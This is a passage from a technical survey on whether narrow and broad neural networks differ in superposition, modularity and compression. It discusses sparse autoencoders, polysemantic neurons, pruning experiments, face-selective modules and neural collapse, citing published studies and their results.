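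However, these formulas omit constant factors and describe well-designed directions, which training may not find. They also cover only storage, while a layer may also have to combine stored features into new ones, such as "wheel and handlebar". For one family of such pairwise tasks, the survey reports that a network of fixed depth and numerical precision needs width that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of outputs. Storing those outputs requires only logarithmic growth. Breadth could therefore require much more width if the model has to compute many more things as well as recognise them.

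### What a sparse autoencoder recovers

In a trained network, researchers don't know the feature directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates them from the network's activations. Its first layer, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activations f, most of which are zero. Its second layer, the decoder, multiplies each fᵢ by a learned direction wᵢ and adds up the results to give a reconstruction x̂. The collection of learned directions is the dictionary. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, training minimises the average of

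|x − x̂|² + λ × sum of fᵢ|wᵢ|

The second term penalises activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a pentagon with directions of length 1, the activation vector for fur alone equals 1 times the fur direction, but it also equals 1.62 times the water direction plus 1.62 times the wheels direction. Both descriptions reconstruct the vector exactly, but the sum in the penalty is 1 for the first and 3.24 for the second, so training favours the description with one feature.

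Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the same middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. After training, they counted a feature as dead if it never activated over ten million tokens.

| Dictionary size | Dead features | Live features (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The layer was the same each time, so neither the dictionary size nor the number of live features shows how many features the network has. A larger dictionary may find rarer features, but it may also split one feature into several, while a smaller one may blend several features into one. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues from theory that both splitting and blending can occur even in small dictionaries, and that they arise when features often occur together. Features probably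 occur together more often in photographs of a single subject than in a broad collection, so an SAE's errors could differ between narrow and broad models.

The number of features active at once also depends on the researcher's choices. All three of these SAEs used fewer than 300 per token on average, but a larger λ generally gives a lower number, and a TopK SAE keeps the k strongest. Suppose two models have SAEs of the same type and size with equally good reconstructions. If one SAE uses fewer active features, a typical activation vector in that model has a shorter description in terms of its dictionary. This comparison doesn't establish how many features the layer stores or whether the network uses them.

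Even the directions that SAEs find need checking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists instability between training runs among the known problems with SAEs. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points.

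### Compressed and modular in every combination

A layer can be both compressed and modular. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) gives an example with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along an axis perpendicular to it. The features interfere within each group but not between groups. Removing the plane would stop a network from playing rock-paper-scissors but would not affect its coin toss.

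The table compares this arrangement with three others. Each has five features and two jobs. "Compressed" means the layer has fewer dimensions than features.

| Combination | Arrangement | Dimensions | Can removing part of the layer stop one job and spare the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular and compressed | A triangle for one job and a perpendicular pair for the other | 3 | Yes |
| Modular and not compressed | One neuron per feature, with three features for one job and two for the other | 5 | Yes |
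| Entangled and compressed | A pentagon, with three features for one job and two for the other | 2 | No |
| Entangled and not compressed | One neuron per feature, but both jobs need all five features | 5 | No |

In the pentagon, at most one feature can be perpendicular to any given direction. Removing a direction therefore weakens at least four of the five readings and affects both jobs. In the last arrangement, the jobs aren't separate even though the features are perfectly separate, so more room wouldn't make that network modular.

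Packing several features into each neuron makes modules of neurons less likely, but still possible. In Ivanov and colleagues' example, a single neuron can represent heads with positive values and tails with negative ones. It's polysemantic, but both of its features serve the same job. This becomes less likely as more features share a neuron. If there are two jobs, each served by half of the features, and the features are assigned to neurons at random, a neuron with two features has a 1 in 2 chance of serving only one job, and a neuron with five has a 1 in 16 chance. Rotating all the feature directions together would mix the jobs in every neuron, but the modules would still exist as groups of directions.

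Packing can even favour such groups. Ivanov and colleagues prove that in toy models that use their full capacity, each feature lies in one of a set of perpendicular subspaces, and features in different subspaces don't interfere. But the set may contain only one subspace, as in the pentagon, and the proof doesn't show that different subspaces serve different functions.

In the experiments by Elhage and colleagues, the arrangement of features depended on which ones occurred together. Features that never appeared together tended to share dimensions, often as opposites, because their interference did no harm. Features that appeared together tended to get perpendicular directions. In one experiment, ten dimensions held two sets of ten features, and the features within a set always appeared together. Each set spread over all ten dimensions. If one set described animals (fur, ears, eyes) and the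 other buildings (corners, windows, doors), removing any direction would damage both sets.

Rock, paper and scissors are alternatives, so their directions can share a plane that no other task uses. The parts of an animal appear together, so in these toy models their directions spread into space that other tasks also use. Whether superposition preserves modules of directions may therefore depend on whether a task's features are alternatives or appear together. Training also matters, since Shi and colleagues describe other toy models in which features that occur together formed clusters.

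There is some evidence that narrow vision models mix different parts of a scene within the same channels. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) examined convolutional networks that classify birds or pets, and reconstructed an image from each channel of a late layer. Every channel retained much of the whole scene. A single shared pattern accounted for 77% of the reconstructions' energy in the bird model and 96% in the pet model. The foreground stood out only when the researchers combined the channels using the positive and negative weights for a class. The paper calls this shared content "superposition", which is a different use of the word, and it doesn't count features. But its results suggest that training on a narrow set of classes doesn't necessarily separate the animal and its background into different channels.

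### Does a broader model have more superposition?

A broad model probably represents more features than a narrow one, but the degree of superposition depends on the number of features per dimension. If a specialised ViT-Base represented 7,680 features in its 768 dimensions, it would have ten per dimension. The largest DINOv3 has 4,096 dimensions, so it would have to represent more than 40,960 features, over five times as many, to exceed that ratio.

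In the toy model, once there were far more available features than dimensions, adding more features had little effect on how many the network learned per dimension. Doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features learned. The number per dimension depended on how rare the features were, so rarity is a better reason than the number of available features to expect more superposition in broad models. Cracks might appear in half of the training photographs for a concrete-inspection model but in only one in ten thousand photographs from the web. If a broad model's features are rarer, it can represent more of them per dimension with little interference.

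A model might also leave many features out. In the simple model studied by *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, training often gave a feature either a whole dimension or none, depending on its importance. Real networks may do something in between, and an SAE can't show which happens because it doesn't give a reliable count of features.

Small models may rely on superposition too. In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) tested this in designs for phones and other small devices, focusing on networks with under 1.5 million parameters. They trained each design on CIFAR-10 with and without SoLU, a function that strengthens a layer's largest activations relative to its small ones, which should suppress interference. SoLU reduced accuracy by nearly 50% in designs using the building blocks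 of MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, but by only about 1% in those using ConvNeXt's.

Hollard and colleagues conclude that the MobileNet designs depend on interference. The evidence is indirect, since SoLU could reduce accuracy for other reasons. MobileNetV3's feature maps were mostly close to perpendicular before the change, which is unexpected if they overlap heavily. Replacing the method that rescales activations inside the MobileNet block also reduced the loss of accuracy to 17%. The experiment does show that networks trained for the same task can respond very differently to the same intervention if their architectures differ.

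### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

Polysemantic neurons can also appear even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that this can happen by chance, because the weights are random at the start of training. One neuron may happen to respond more strongly than any other to two unrelated features. A penalty on activity pushes the network to use a single neuron for each feature, so training can strengthen that neuron's response to both.

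An earlier report on this work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, estimates how often this happens. With m neurons, the chance that two given features start out strongest on the same neuron is 1/m. In half of these cases, one feature makes the activation positive and the other makes it negative. The output ReLU can then tell them apart, so training has no reason to separate them. If they have the same sign, they interfere until at least one of them loses the neuron. With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

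n²/2 × 1/(2m) = n²/(4m)

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range agreed well with the formula. Widening the layer therefore reduces polysemanticity slowly, because chance overlaps persist until the number of neurons is roughly the square of the number of features.

The training data contained only one feature at a time, so sharing a neuron never caused an error. If two features sharing a neuron sometimes appeared together, their opposite activations would cancel, and the resulting errors would push training towards separating them. The effect is probably weaker in real images, but a polysemantic neuron in a crack detector still doesn't show that the detector lacked capacity.

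Neurons can also remain just as polysemantic when their influence becomes more concentrated. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, trained small ViTs on 100 ImageNet categories. They arranged the neurons on an imaginary grid and added a penalty on differences between the weights of adjacent neurons:

penalty = α × sum over adjacent pairs of |wᵢ − wⱼ|²

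They trained three networks at each of three values of α. To measure the influence of a group of neurons, they took the 16 neurons that a category activated most, copied their activations from an image of that category into an image of another, and measured how much the first category's score changed. The causal ratio is this change divided by the change from copying the activations of 16 random neurons.

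| Measure | No penalty (α = 0) | Strong penalty (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal ratio | 1.68 | 2.79 |
| Neuron selectivity (1 = responds to one category) | 0.234 | 0.236 |
| Principal components needed for 95% of variance | 167 | 142 |
| Active SAE features | 1,274 | 1,134 |
| Accuracy | 61.2% | 59.6% |

The most activated neurons had more influence under the penalty, but the change in selectivity was not statistically significant. The networks also used about 15% fewer principal components, so the penalty compressed them somewhat. The 11% fall in active SAE features is less reliable. The paper reports more than a thousand active features, but the TopK SAE it describes keeps only 32. Differences in accuracy also accounted for 72% of the variation in the feature count across the nine networks.

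The large rise in the causal ratio doesn't establish that the penalty created modules. Ranka and colleagues chose the 16 neurons by activation, not by position, and under the strong penalty these neurons were only 6% closer together on the grid. When the results were averaged by network, with three networks in each group, the increase wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). It was highly significant only when the researchers treated the 60 combinations of network and category as separate observations. The test also measured only whether a group of neurons affects its own category, while a double dissociation would require other categories to be largely unaffected.

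## Does training on a narrow task produce modules?

The argument that training on a narrow task produces modules is that such a task needs fewer features and computations than a broad one. There would then be less pressure on a network to use the same neurons or directions for several purposes, so its computations would fall into separate parts.

The argument is strongest when the two models are the same size. Suppose two ViT-Base models each have 768 dimensions. One needs 300 features to find cracks in concrete, and the other needs 30,000 to handle any photograph. The crack detector has room for 300 perpendicular directions, so a researcher could remove one feature without disturbing the others. The general model's features have to overlap, so removing any direction would affect many of them.

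But a network with room to keep features apart won't necessarily do so, because ordinary training rewards correct outputs. If a crack detector gives the right answers, its loss is the same whether texture and shape have their own neurons or share them. The third step therefore needs evidence that networks separate their computations when nothing forces them to share.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

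Reproducing a single picture is about as narrow as a task can be. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. Running the network at every position draws the whole picture. A hidden neuron's activations at all these positions also form a picture, so a researcher can see everything each neuron does.

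The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing one or more parents from a set of 15. An evolutionary algorithm then made altered copies of the networks that generated the chosen pictures, changing the weights and occasionally adding neurons or connections. The site set no target. Among the skull's ancestors, left-right symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, and a face with eyes and a mouth appeared before anything that looked like a skull.

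To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved one into an ordinary layered network that computes exactly the same function. They gave this architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error, until its skull looked identical to the evolved network's.

The evolved network's neurons show symmetric patterns from the early layers onward, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network contains many more, including fine-grained patches that resemble no part of a skull, and it seems to have no symmetric pattern before the output layer.

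Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry.

They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same work for each side of the skull. It is entangled because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. They hypothesise that networks trained towards a fixed objective, usually by gradient descent, tend to end up this way. The opposite ideal, a unified factored representation, computes each thing once and keeps independent things apart.

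This counts against the third step of the argument. The evolved network shows that a well-separated solution is possible in this architecture, but training on the narrow task didn't produce one.

The trained network's functions might still lie in separate directions that can't be seen in any single neuron. To check, Kumar and colleagues looked at the principal components of each layer and changed the weights in random directions. The evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways, while the trained one still didn't. However, they didn't search for the rotation or linear map that best separates the functions, which Saha and colleagues did in recurrent networks. They also judged the patterns by eye and didn't measure a double dissociation.

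The comparison has other limits. The networks are tiny, and the two searches differed in more than the use of gradient descent. Picbreeder's networks started simple and grew, and its visitors may have favoured symmetric pictures because people tend to like symmetry. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley, who gave the same kind of evolutionary algorithm a Picbreeder picture as a fixed target. The algorithm produced networks with more neurons and connections than the originals, so having a fixed target may matter more than using gradient descent.

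The study also has no broad model to compare with the narrow one. Kumar and colleagues treat the skull as a small-scale version of everything a large model does, and suspect that large models are fractured too. GPT-3, for example, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets both right. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained to draw many skulls might eventually represent symmetry only once, or might become more fractured. In the first case, broader training would have produced the better-separated network. They leave this experiment to future work.

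### A penalty on irregular neurons

A follow-up showed that gradient descent can do better with help. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained networks to draw a Picbreeder butterfly while a second network, the "unified factored organizer", tried to compress their activations. The main network minimised

total loss = error in the picture + λ × error in reconstructing the activations

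where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one version, the organizer received a neuron's activations at all 65,536 pixel positions, squeezed them into two numbers and tried to restore the original pattern. A simple, regular pattern is easier to restore than a patchwork, so the penalty favours regular neurons. An organizer that adapted to every pattern would gradually stop penalising the messy ones. Sheppard and colleagues therefore updated it using only the quarter of each neuron's activations that it already reconstructed best.

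In the successful networks, more neurons had symmetric patterns and some picked out prominent parts of the butterfly. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the penalised networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. In the version described above, many of the regular neurons were also redundant and, as with dropout, near-copies can make a network look orderly even when its parts don't do different jobs.

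Sheppard and colleagues also tested the method on small transformers learning to divide whole numbers modulo 97. Such networks often memorise the training problems long before they can solve new ones, a delayed improvement known as grokking. With an ordinary penalty on large weights, the median network needed 98,000 training steps to solve at least 99% of the new problems. Adding an organizer for the attention weights cut this to 8,000. In another version, even an organizer with fixed random weights cut the number of steps to 33,000, perhaps because it pushed the activations to vary in only a few ways.

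The speed-up is evidence that regular representations help a network to generalise, but nobody has tested whether the functions of these networks can be removed separately. Because the regularity came from an added penalty, the experiments aren't evidence that training on a narrow task produces it without one.

### A narrow task that needs broad training

The first step of the argument, that a narrow task needs fewer computations, is false for at least one kind of task. Michaud and colleagues showed this using parity, which is 1 if a set of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise.

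Suppose the input contains six bits, 1 0 1 1 0 1, and two switches, A and B. The task is to find the parity of bits 1 and 4 if only A is on, and of bits 2 and 6 if only B is on. If both are on, the task is to find the parity of all four bits.

| Switches on | Bits that count | Their values | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 4 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 and 6 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1, 2, 4 and 6 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

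The network receives only inputs and correct answers, so it has to learn which bits matter. For the combined task, it could learn all four relevant bits at once. But if it has already learned the two smaller tasks, it only needs to compute the parity of their answers. Here the answers are 0 and 1, so the parity is 1.

The actual experiment used 64 bits and four small tasks, each depending on its own four bits, so the composite task depended on 16. When training included the small tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within two billion examples, although only a fifth of those examples were composite. When every example was composite, none of the 40 networks learned it in that many.

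Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks computed the four small parities in their first hidden layer and combined them in the second. Depth helped, since only 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer succeeded, and they learned much more slowly. But the single-layer networks still did better than networks trained on the composite task alone, so combining results across layers can't be the whole explanation.

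If the suggested solution is right, the composite task requires the same four small computations whether or not training includes them as separate tasks. Narrowing the training data only removed the examples that made them easy to learn. Similarly, a crack detector might have to tell shadows from gaps even if nobody asks it to identify shadows.

This can't be true of every narrow task. Michaud and colleagues call their parity task "fairly contrived" and point out that developers can train many specialised models on data from a single domain. The experiment shows that the number of outputs is a poor guide to the number of computations, though the two may still be related.

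### Pruning a network down to one job

The second step is the claim that a network with few computations gains little by sharing parts between them. To test how separately a network handles a small set of tasks, Michaud and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on eight parity tasks. Three small tasks and their composite depended on one set of bits, and the other three and their composite depended on a second set that did not overlap with the first. An engineer could therefore easily keep the two families apart.

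Training on a narrow task didn't reliably produce modules. A picture of one network's weights showed dense connections without obvious structure. The researchers then pruned the network for the first composite task, removing the neurons whose ablation least changed the error on that task. Next, they trained it on composite examples for 1,000 steps, too few to learn such a task from scratch. If accuracy recovered, some of the network's mechanism for the task must have survived the pruning.

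Pruning as hard as possible while keeping the first composite task recoverable often left part of the second recoverable too, so the neurons that the first task needed were evidently also supporting the second. But entanglement varied greatly with the random starting weights. In some networks, pruning for one task reliably destroyed the other. The same small set of tasks, learned by the same method, can therefore produce either a fairly modular network or an entangled one.

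A penalty called the group lasso made pruning much cleaner. It treats all the weights into and out of a neuron, along with its bias, as one group and adds

penalty = λ × sum over neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights)

A neuron with weights of 0.3 and 0.4 adds 0.5 to the sum. Dividing both weights by ten reduces this to 0.05, but the penalty still pushes them just as hard, so it can push an unneeded neuron's weights all the way to zero. An ordinary penalty on squared weights pushes less as the weights shrink, so it tends to leave many small ones.

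Michaud and colleagues applied a group lasso penalty while training the network further on the first composite task alone. The connections became sparse, the network tolerated heavier pruning, and the second composite task could not be recovered at any level of pruning. This is a good way to make a narrow network from a broader one, but the result isn't evidence that the penalty put the two tasks into separate modules, because it erased the second task.

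They also compared three ways of making a small network that recognises only the even digits in MNIST: training it from scratch, distilling it from a network that recognised all ten digits, and pruning that larger network. Pruning generally needed fewer neurons and less data to reach 97% accuracy. The other two methods couldn't consistently reach that accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. This gives the first step some support, since a narrow task can fit into a very small part of a larger network. But training on the narrow task from scratch was a worse way to find such a compact solution than pruning.

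Researchers who pruned the language model Llama-3.2-1B to predict Python code found no distinct group of neurons for that task. They removed the neurons that an approximate ablation score rated least important for it. After moderate retraining, the model did no better than one from which they had removed neurons at random. If Python had depended on its own set of neurons, and the score had identified them, keeping those neurons should have helped.

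The score correlated only moderately with the effect of real ablations, so it might have missed a group of Python neurons. Retraining could also have hidden differences between the two pruned models. The test covers whole neurons, so the skill could still occupy a separate subspace. Michaud and colleagues didn't check whether the pruned model had lost its other abilities.

They conclude that whether narrow versions of today's models are possible depends on how a general model's abilities are organised. If the model is a large collection of task-specific circuits, developers should be able to move the relevant ones into a smaller model. But there may be no narrow part to extract that is as capable as the whole if the model's abilities come from a single unified algorithm.

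### Training on faces and objects

A rival view is that modules come from having several separable tasks rather than few. The 11-task recurrent networks fit this view, and Béna and Goodman found that modules specialised more when their inputs were independent and neurons or connections were scarce. The best-known evidence from vision comes from Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*. To find out why the human brain has regions devoted to faces, they trained convolutional networks to recognise faces, objects or both.

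The joint network, a VGG-16, learned to recognise 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object. It had a single output layer for all 2,137 categories, so its architecture didn't reserve any neurons for faces. Networks trained on only one of the two tasks did poorly on the other. This suggests that the tasks work best with different features, so a joint network could benefit from keeping those features separate.

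Dobs and colleagues tested whether the joint network had separated the two tasks by ablating filters and measuring the damage to each task. Miao (2025), who used the same network in later experiments, describes the selected filters as the 20% in the last convolutional layer whose removal did most harm to a given task. Removing the face filters was therefore bound to harm face recognition, but it did much less harm to object recognition. Likewise, removing the object filters harmed object recognition much more than face recognition. The network had developed largely separate systems for the two tasks, although it was not explicitly trained to do so. Dobs and colleagues found the same tendency, to varying degrees, for other visual categories.

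This is some of the clearest evidence of functional modularity in a vision model, and it comes from the broader network, which was trained jointly on faces and objects. A network trained only to recognise faces has no object system to separate from its face system. The joint network is still a supervised classifier, far narrower than DINOv3 or a VLM. Its face and object images also came from different collections, so some filters could have specialised in differences such as framing or background.

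Other networks have developed face-sensitive parts without learning to recognise faces. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2021) describes an AlexNet trained on 662,619 ImageNet photographs after the researchers removed those containing faces. A classifier using the network's last convolutional layer still told faces from objects with 86.5% accuracy, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary AlexNet.

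Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, retrained only the last layer of five ImageNet-trained networks to distinguish faces from objects. All five reached more than 97% accuracy on new images. Among the units feeding into the last layer, 10% to 20% had activations that tracked correct answers about faces, and 20% to 30% tracked correct answers about objects. Since the earlier layers didn't change, those units must have existed before the networks learned the face task. They might have developed partly from faces in the original training images. Zhao and colleagues describe ImageNet's faces as blurred, but *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* (2025) notes that faces remain in many of the object photographs it took from ImageNet.

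These results conflict less with those of Dobs and colleagues than they might seem to, because telling a face from a chair is easier than telling two people apart. Zhao and colleagues did also retrain the last layers to recognise 1,000 people, and concluded that identity recognition can emerge from object features. But a feature can help recognise faces without belonging to a separate face module, and their evidence about individual units comes from correlation, not ablation. Lado (2025), who compared measures of face selectivity with the effects of ablation, says it is still unclear how such measures relate to behaviour.

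The boundaries between systems may also be less sharp than they appear from the ablations. Dyck (2025) examined units that respond to faces, to bodies or to both, and found that they formed a gradient rather than strict categories. In the middle and later layers, a classifier could identify people better from face-selective or mixed units than from body-selective or unselective ones. Some information about identity was therefore available in units that also responded to bodies.

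Training a network on two tasks does not always lead it to develop good features for both. Avcu, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *A tale of two lexica*, trained recurrent networks to map the sound of a word to its pronunciation, its meaning or both. The network trained on both tasks learned less efficient features than the two networks trained on a single task. Both tasks used the same recordings, whereas Dobs and colleagues used each photograph for only one task, naming either a person or an object. That may be one reason for the different outcomes, though the architectures and tests also differed.

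### Which functions to separate

Whether a group of neurons counts as a module depends on which functions are listed. Suppose that ablating a group leaves a network unable to recognise cars or buses but doesn't affect its recognition of dogs or cats. If the list contains "vehicles" and "animals", the group is a vehicle module. If it contains "cars", "buses", "dogs" and "cats", the same group entangles two functions. Both lists are valid, so comparing the modularity of two models means little unless both are tested on the same list.

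A crack detector's modularity is undefined if finding cracks is the only function tested. A fair test has to use subtasks that both a crack detector and a general model might perform, such as detecting edges, analysing texture, recognising shape or finding the parts of an object.

Some of these functions depend on others. If a network computes shapes from edges, ablating its edge detectors will also damage shape recognition, however neatly the network is organised. Edges and shape are therefore a poor pair to test for a double dissociation, even though ablating the shape system might spare edge detection. Texture and shape are a better pair because neither has to be an input to the other. The same is true of two parts of one object, such as the skull's eyes and mouth in a very narrow task.

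Colour and shape processing can also separate when a network is trained on a single task. *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams* (2024) describes a version of AlexNet with two unconnected streams of convolutional layers. The network learned only to classify objects, but one stream came to respond to colour and the other to edge orientation. The colour stream helped classify living things, and the shape stream helped classify both living and non-living things. The researcher built in the two streams, so training determined only what each one did. *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective* (2024) cites Dobs and colleagues' joint network as a sign that segregation can also arise within a single pathway.

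The functions on the list can include ones that the model didn't learn to output. *Emergence of Interpretable Functional Specialization in Neural Networks* (2023) cites work by Schwartz and colleagues, who trained one network to recognise people and another to recognise facial expressions. In deeper layers, the features that distinguished people became more nearly perpendicular to those that distinguished expressions. This is a promising sign that narrow models can separate functions by direction, although the network may not use perpendicular features separately.

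To test whether a crack detector and a general model have separate modules for shape and texture, researchers could make two sets of images. In the first, all the concrete would have the same surface texture, and only the shape of a line would distinguish a crack from a harmless joint. In the second, no line would be visible, and only the texture would differ between cracked and sound concrete. The general model would need a small readout, trained on ordinary photographs, to answer "cracked" or "sound". The researchers would then look for a shape subspace and a texture subspace in each model, using the same method at the same relative depth, and ablate them one at a time. If ablating the shape subspace reduced accuracy only on the shape images, and ablating the texture subspace reduced it only on the texture images, the two would be separate modules in that model.

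The scores would need adjusting for each model's starting accuracy. On a task with two possible answers, a model that starts at 95% can lose 45 percentage points before it falls to chance, while one that starts at 70% can lose only 20. The double dissociation index would therefore be higher for the more accurate model even if both were equally modular. Dividing each drop in accuracy by the largest possible drop would correct for this.

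The crack detector might also fail the texture test before any ablation because it learned to detect only lines. Its index would then be zero, the same as for a model whose texture and shape systems were completely entangled. A model can't separate a function it never learned, so researchers would have to record the texture function as missing.

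## Do specialised models compress images more than general ones?

The ideal test of whether specialised models compress images more than general ones would compare two models that differ only in the range of tasks they learn. Published studies carry out only parts of this test, and several measure something other than compression.

### Nine ways to train one classifier

*Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known evidence that training for one task discards information that other tasks need. It compares ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with nine different losses. The usual loss, softmax cross-entropy, turns the scores for the 1,000 categories into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct one. Label smoothing sets the target for the correct category slightly below full confidence. Sigmoid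 treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question, cosine softmax uses only the angle between the representation and each category's weights, and squared error pulls every score towards a fixed target. The other four keep the usual loss but restrain the last layer by randomly switching off some of its inputs (dropout), penalising its weights, penalising large scores, or rescaling the scores to a standard length.

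They measured how tightly each network packed its categories together in the last hidden layer:

R² = 1 − (average distance between images of the same category ÷ average distance between any two images)

The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If, on average, two photographs of mud turtles are 0.3 apart and any two photographs are 0.6 apart, R² is 0.5. Full neural collapse gives an R² of 1.

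The researchers then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its last hidden layer to recognise new sets of categories. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ImageNet and on three of the eight new datasets, averaged over the eight networks trained with each loss function.

| Loss | ImageNet | R² | Foods | Car models | Pet breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0 | 0.35 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
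| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.42 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Sigmoid | 77.9 | 0.43 | 73.4 | 56.1 | 92.5 |
| Dropout | 77.5 | 0.46 | 72.6 | 54.7 | 92.6 |
| Rescaled scores | 77.8 | 0.52 | 66.3 | 45.4 | 92.0 |
| Penalty on last-layer weights | 77.7 | 0.57 | 70.6 | 50.3 | 92.4 |
| Penalty on large scores | 77.7 | 0.60 | 68.1 | 48.3 | 92.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.64 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

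Every alternative grouped images of the same category more tightly than softmax, and all except squared error were significantly more accurate on ImageNet. They were mostly less accurate on the new datasets, where the rank correlation between R² and average accuracy was −0.93. Cosine softmax was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than softmax on ImageNet but 23.6 points less accurate on car models. A network that gives every sports car nearly the same vector can't easily distinguish one model from another.

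Pet breeds are an exception that fits this explanation. Of the 37 breeds in that dataset, 25 are ImageNet categories, so the networks had kept the differences needed to tell breeds apart. The tightly packed representations also outperformed softmax's when Kornblith and colleagues retrained a classifier for the original 1,000 categories on only 40,000 images.

Some of the compression brought no benefit even on ImageNet. Raising the temperature setting in cosine softmax from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but increased R² from 0.56 to 0.77 and cut accuracy at identifying car models from 45.1% to 25.7%.

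These effects appeared late in the network, and the first two thirds of the layers were very similar whichever loss the researchers used. When they retrained the whole network on each new dataset, instead of only adding a classifier, the nine losses gave average accuracies between 85.1% and 86.4%, with softmax at 86.2%. So the early layers still contained the information the new tasks needed, or at least provided a good starting point for learning it.

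The experiment is good evidence that compressing for one set of categories hurts performance on others. But all nine groups of networks were trained on the same task, so it can't establish that a narrow task leads to more compression than a broad one. Softmax, the standard way to train a classifier, also produced the least compression of the nine.

### Keeping a classifier from collapsing

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) later examined the same trade-off across the layers of a VGG network trained on 100 ImageNet categories. Layers with more neural collapse were less useful for recognising new categories (a correlation of −0.60) and more useful for detecting images from outside the training categories (0.77). These are correlations across the layers of one network, and later layers differ from earlier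 ones in many ways besides collapse.

Harun and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that pushes each image's vector away from its nearest neighbour in the batch, which keeps the main network from collapsing. They also attached a small network after the main one, with fixed weights that force its output towards the regular simplex of full collapse. The combined model did well at both recognising new categories and detecting unfamiliar images.

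A specialised model can therefore collapse its categories at the end and keep a varied representation just before. Engineers can choose how compressed the model is, so a narrow task doesn't determine it. Harun and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that the degree of collapse in intermediate layers depended heavily on the training data, including the number of categories, image resolution and the use of altered copies of images.

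The one comparison of larger encoders that includes supervised ones is *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025), which scored how sensitive each layer of a vision transformer is to an image's global structure. CLIP-trained transformers retained this sensitivity much better than supervised ones, although they lost some of it in their last few layers. This favours the claim that specialised models compress images more. But the models' ranking doesn't follow how broad their training was. DINOv2, trained on 142 million images, scored significantly worse than CLIP, and also worse than masked autoencoders (MAE), which learn to fill in the hidden parts of a picture and were trained on a dataset about the size of ImageNet.

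### What captions keep

CLIP and DINO are both general encoders, but only CLIP learns from captions. Comparing the published versions reveals little about the effect of captions because, counting repeats, CLIP was trained on 12.8 billion image-caption pairs and the original DINO on only 384 million images. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed this difference by training both from scratch on the same 10 million captioned images, without giving DINO the captions. Both used the ViT-Base architecture and made the same number of passes through the data.

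Linear classifiers trained on the two encoders did almost equally well on ImageNet, with 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO. CLIP was much better at telling apart car models (74.7% against 54.1%) and bird species (52.3% against 43.0%), and slightly worse on flowers (78.7% against 80.7%).

Training to match captions preserved more fine distinctions than training on ImageNet's categories did, even though a caption is also a kind of label. This complicates the simple reading of the supervised results, that training on labels erases fine distinctions. The difference may arise because web captions often name the specific car or bird, in which case whether language compresses an image depends on what people write about it.

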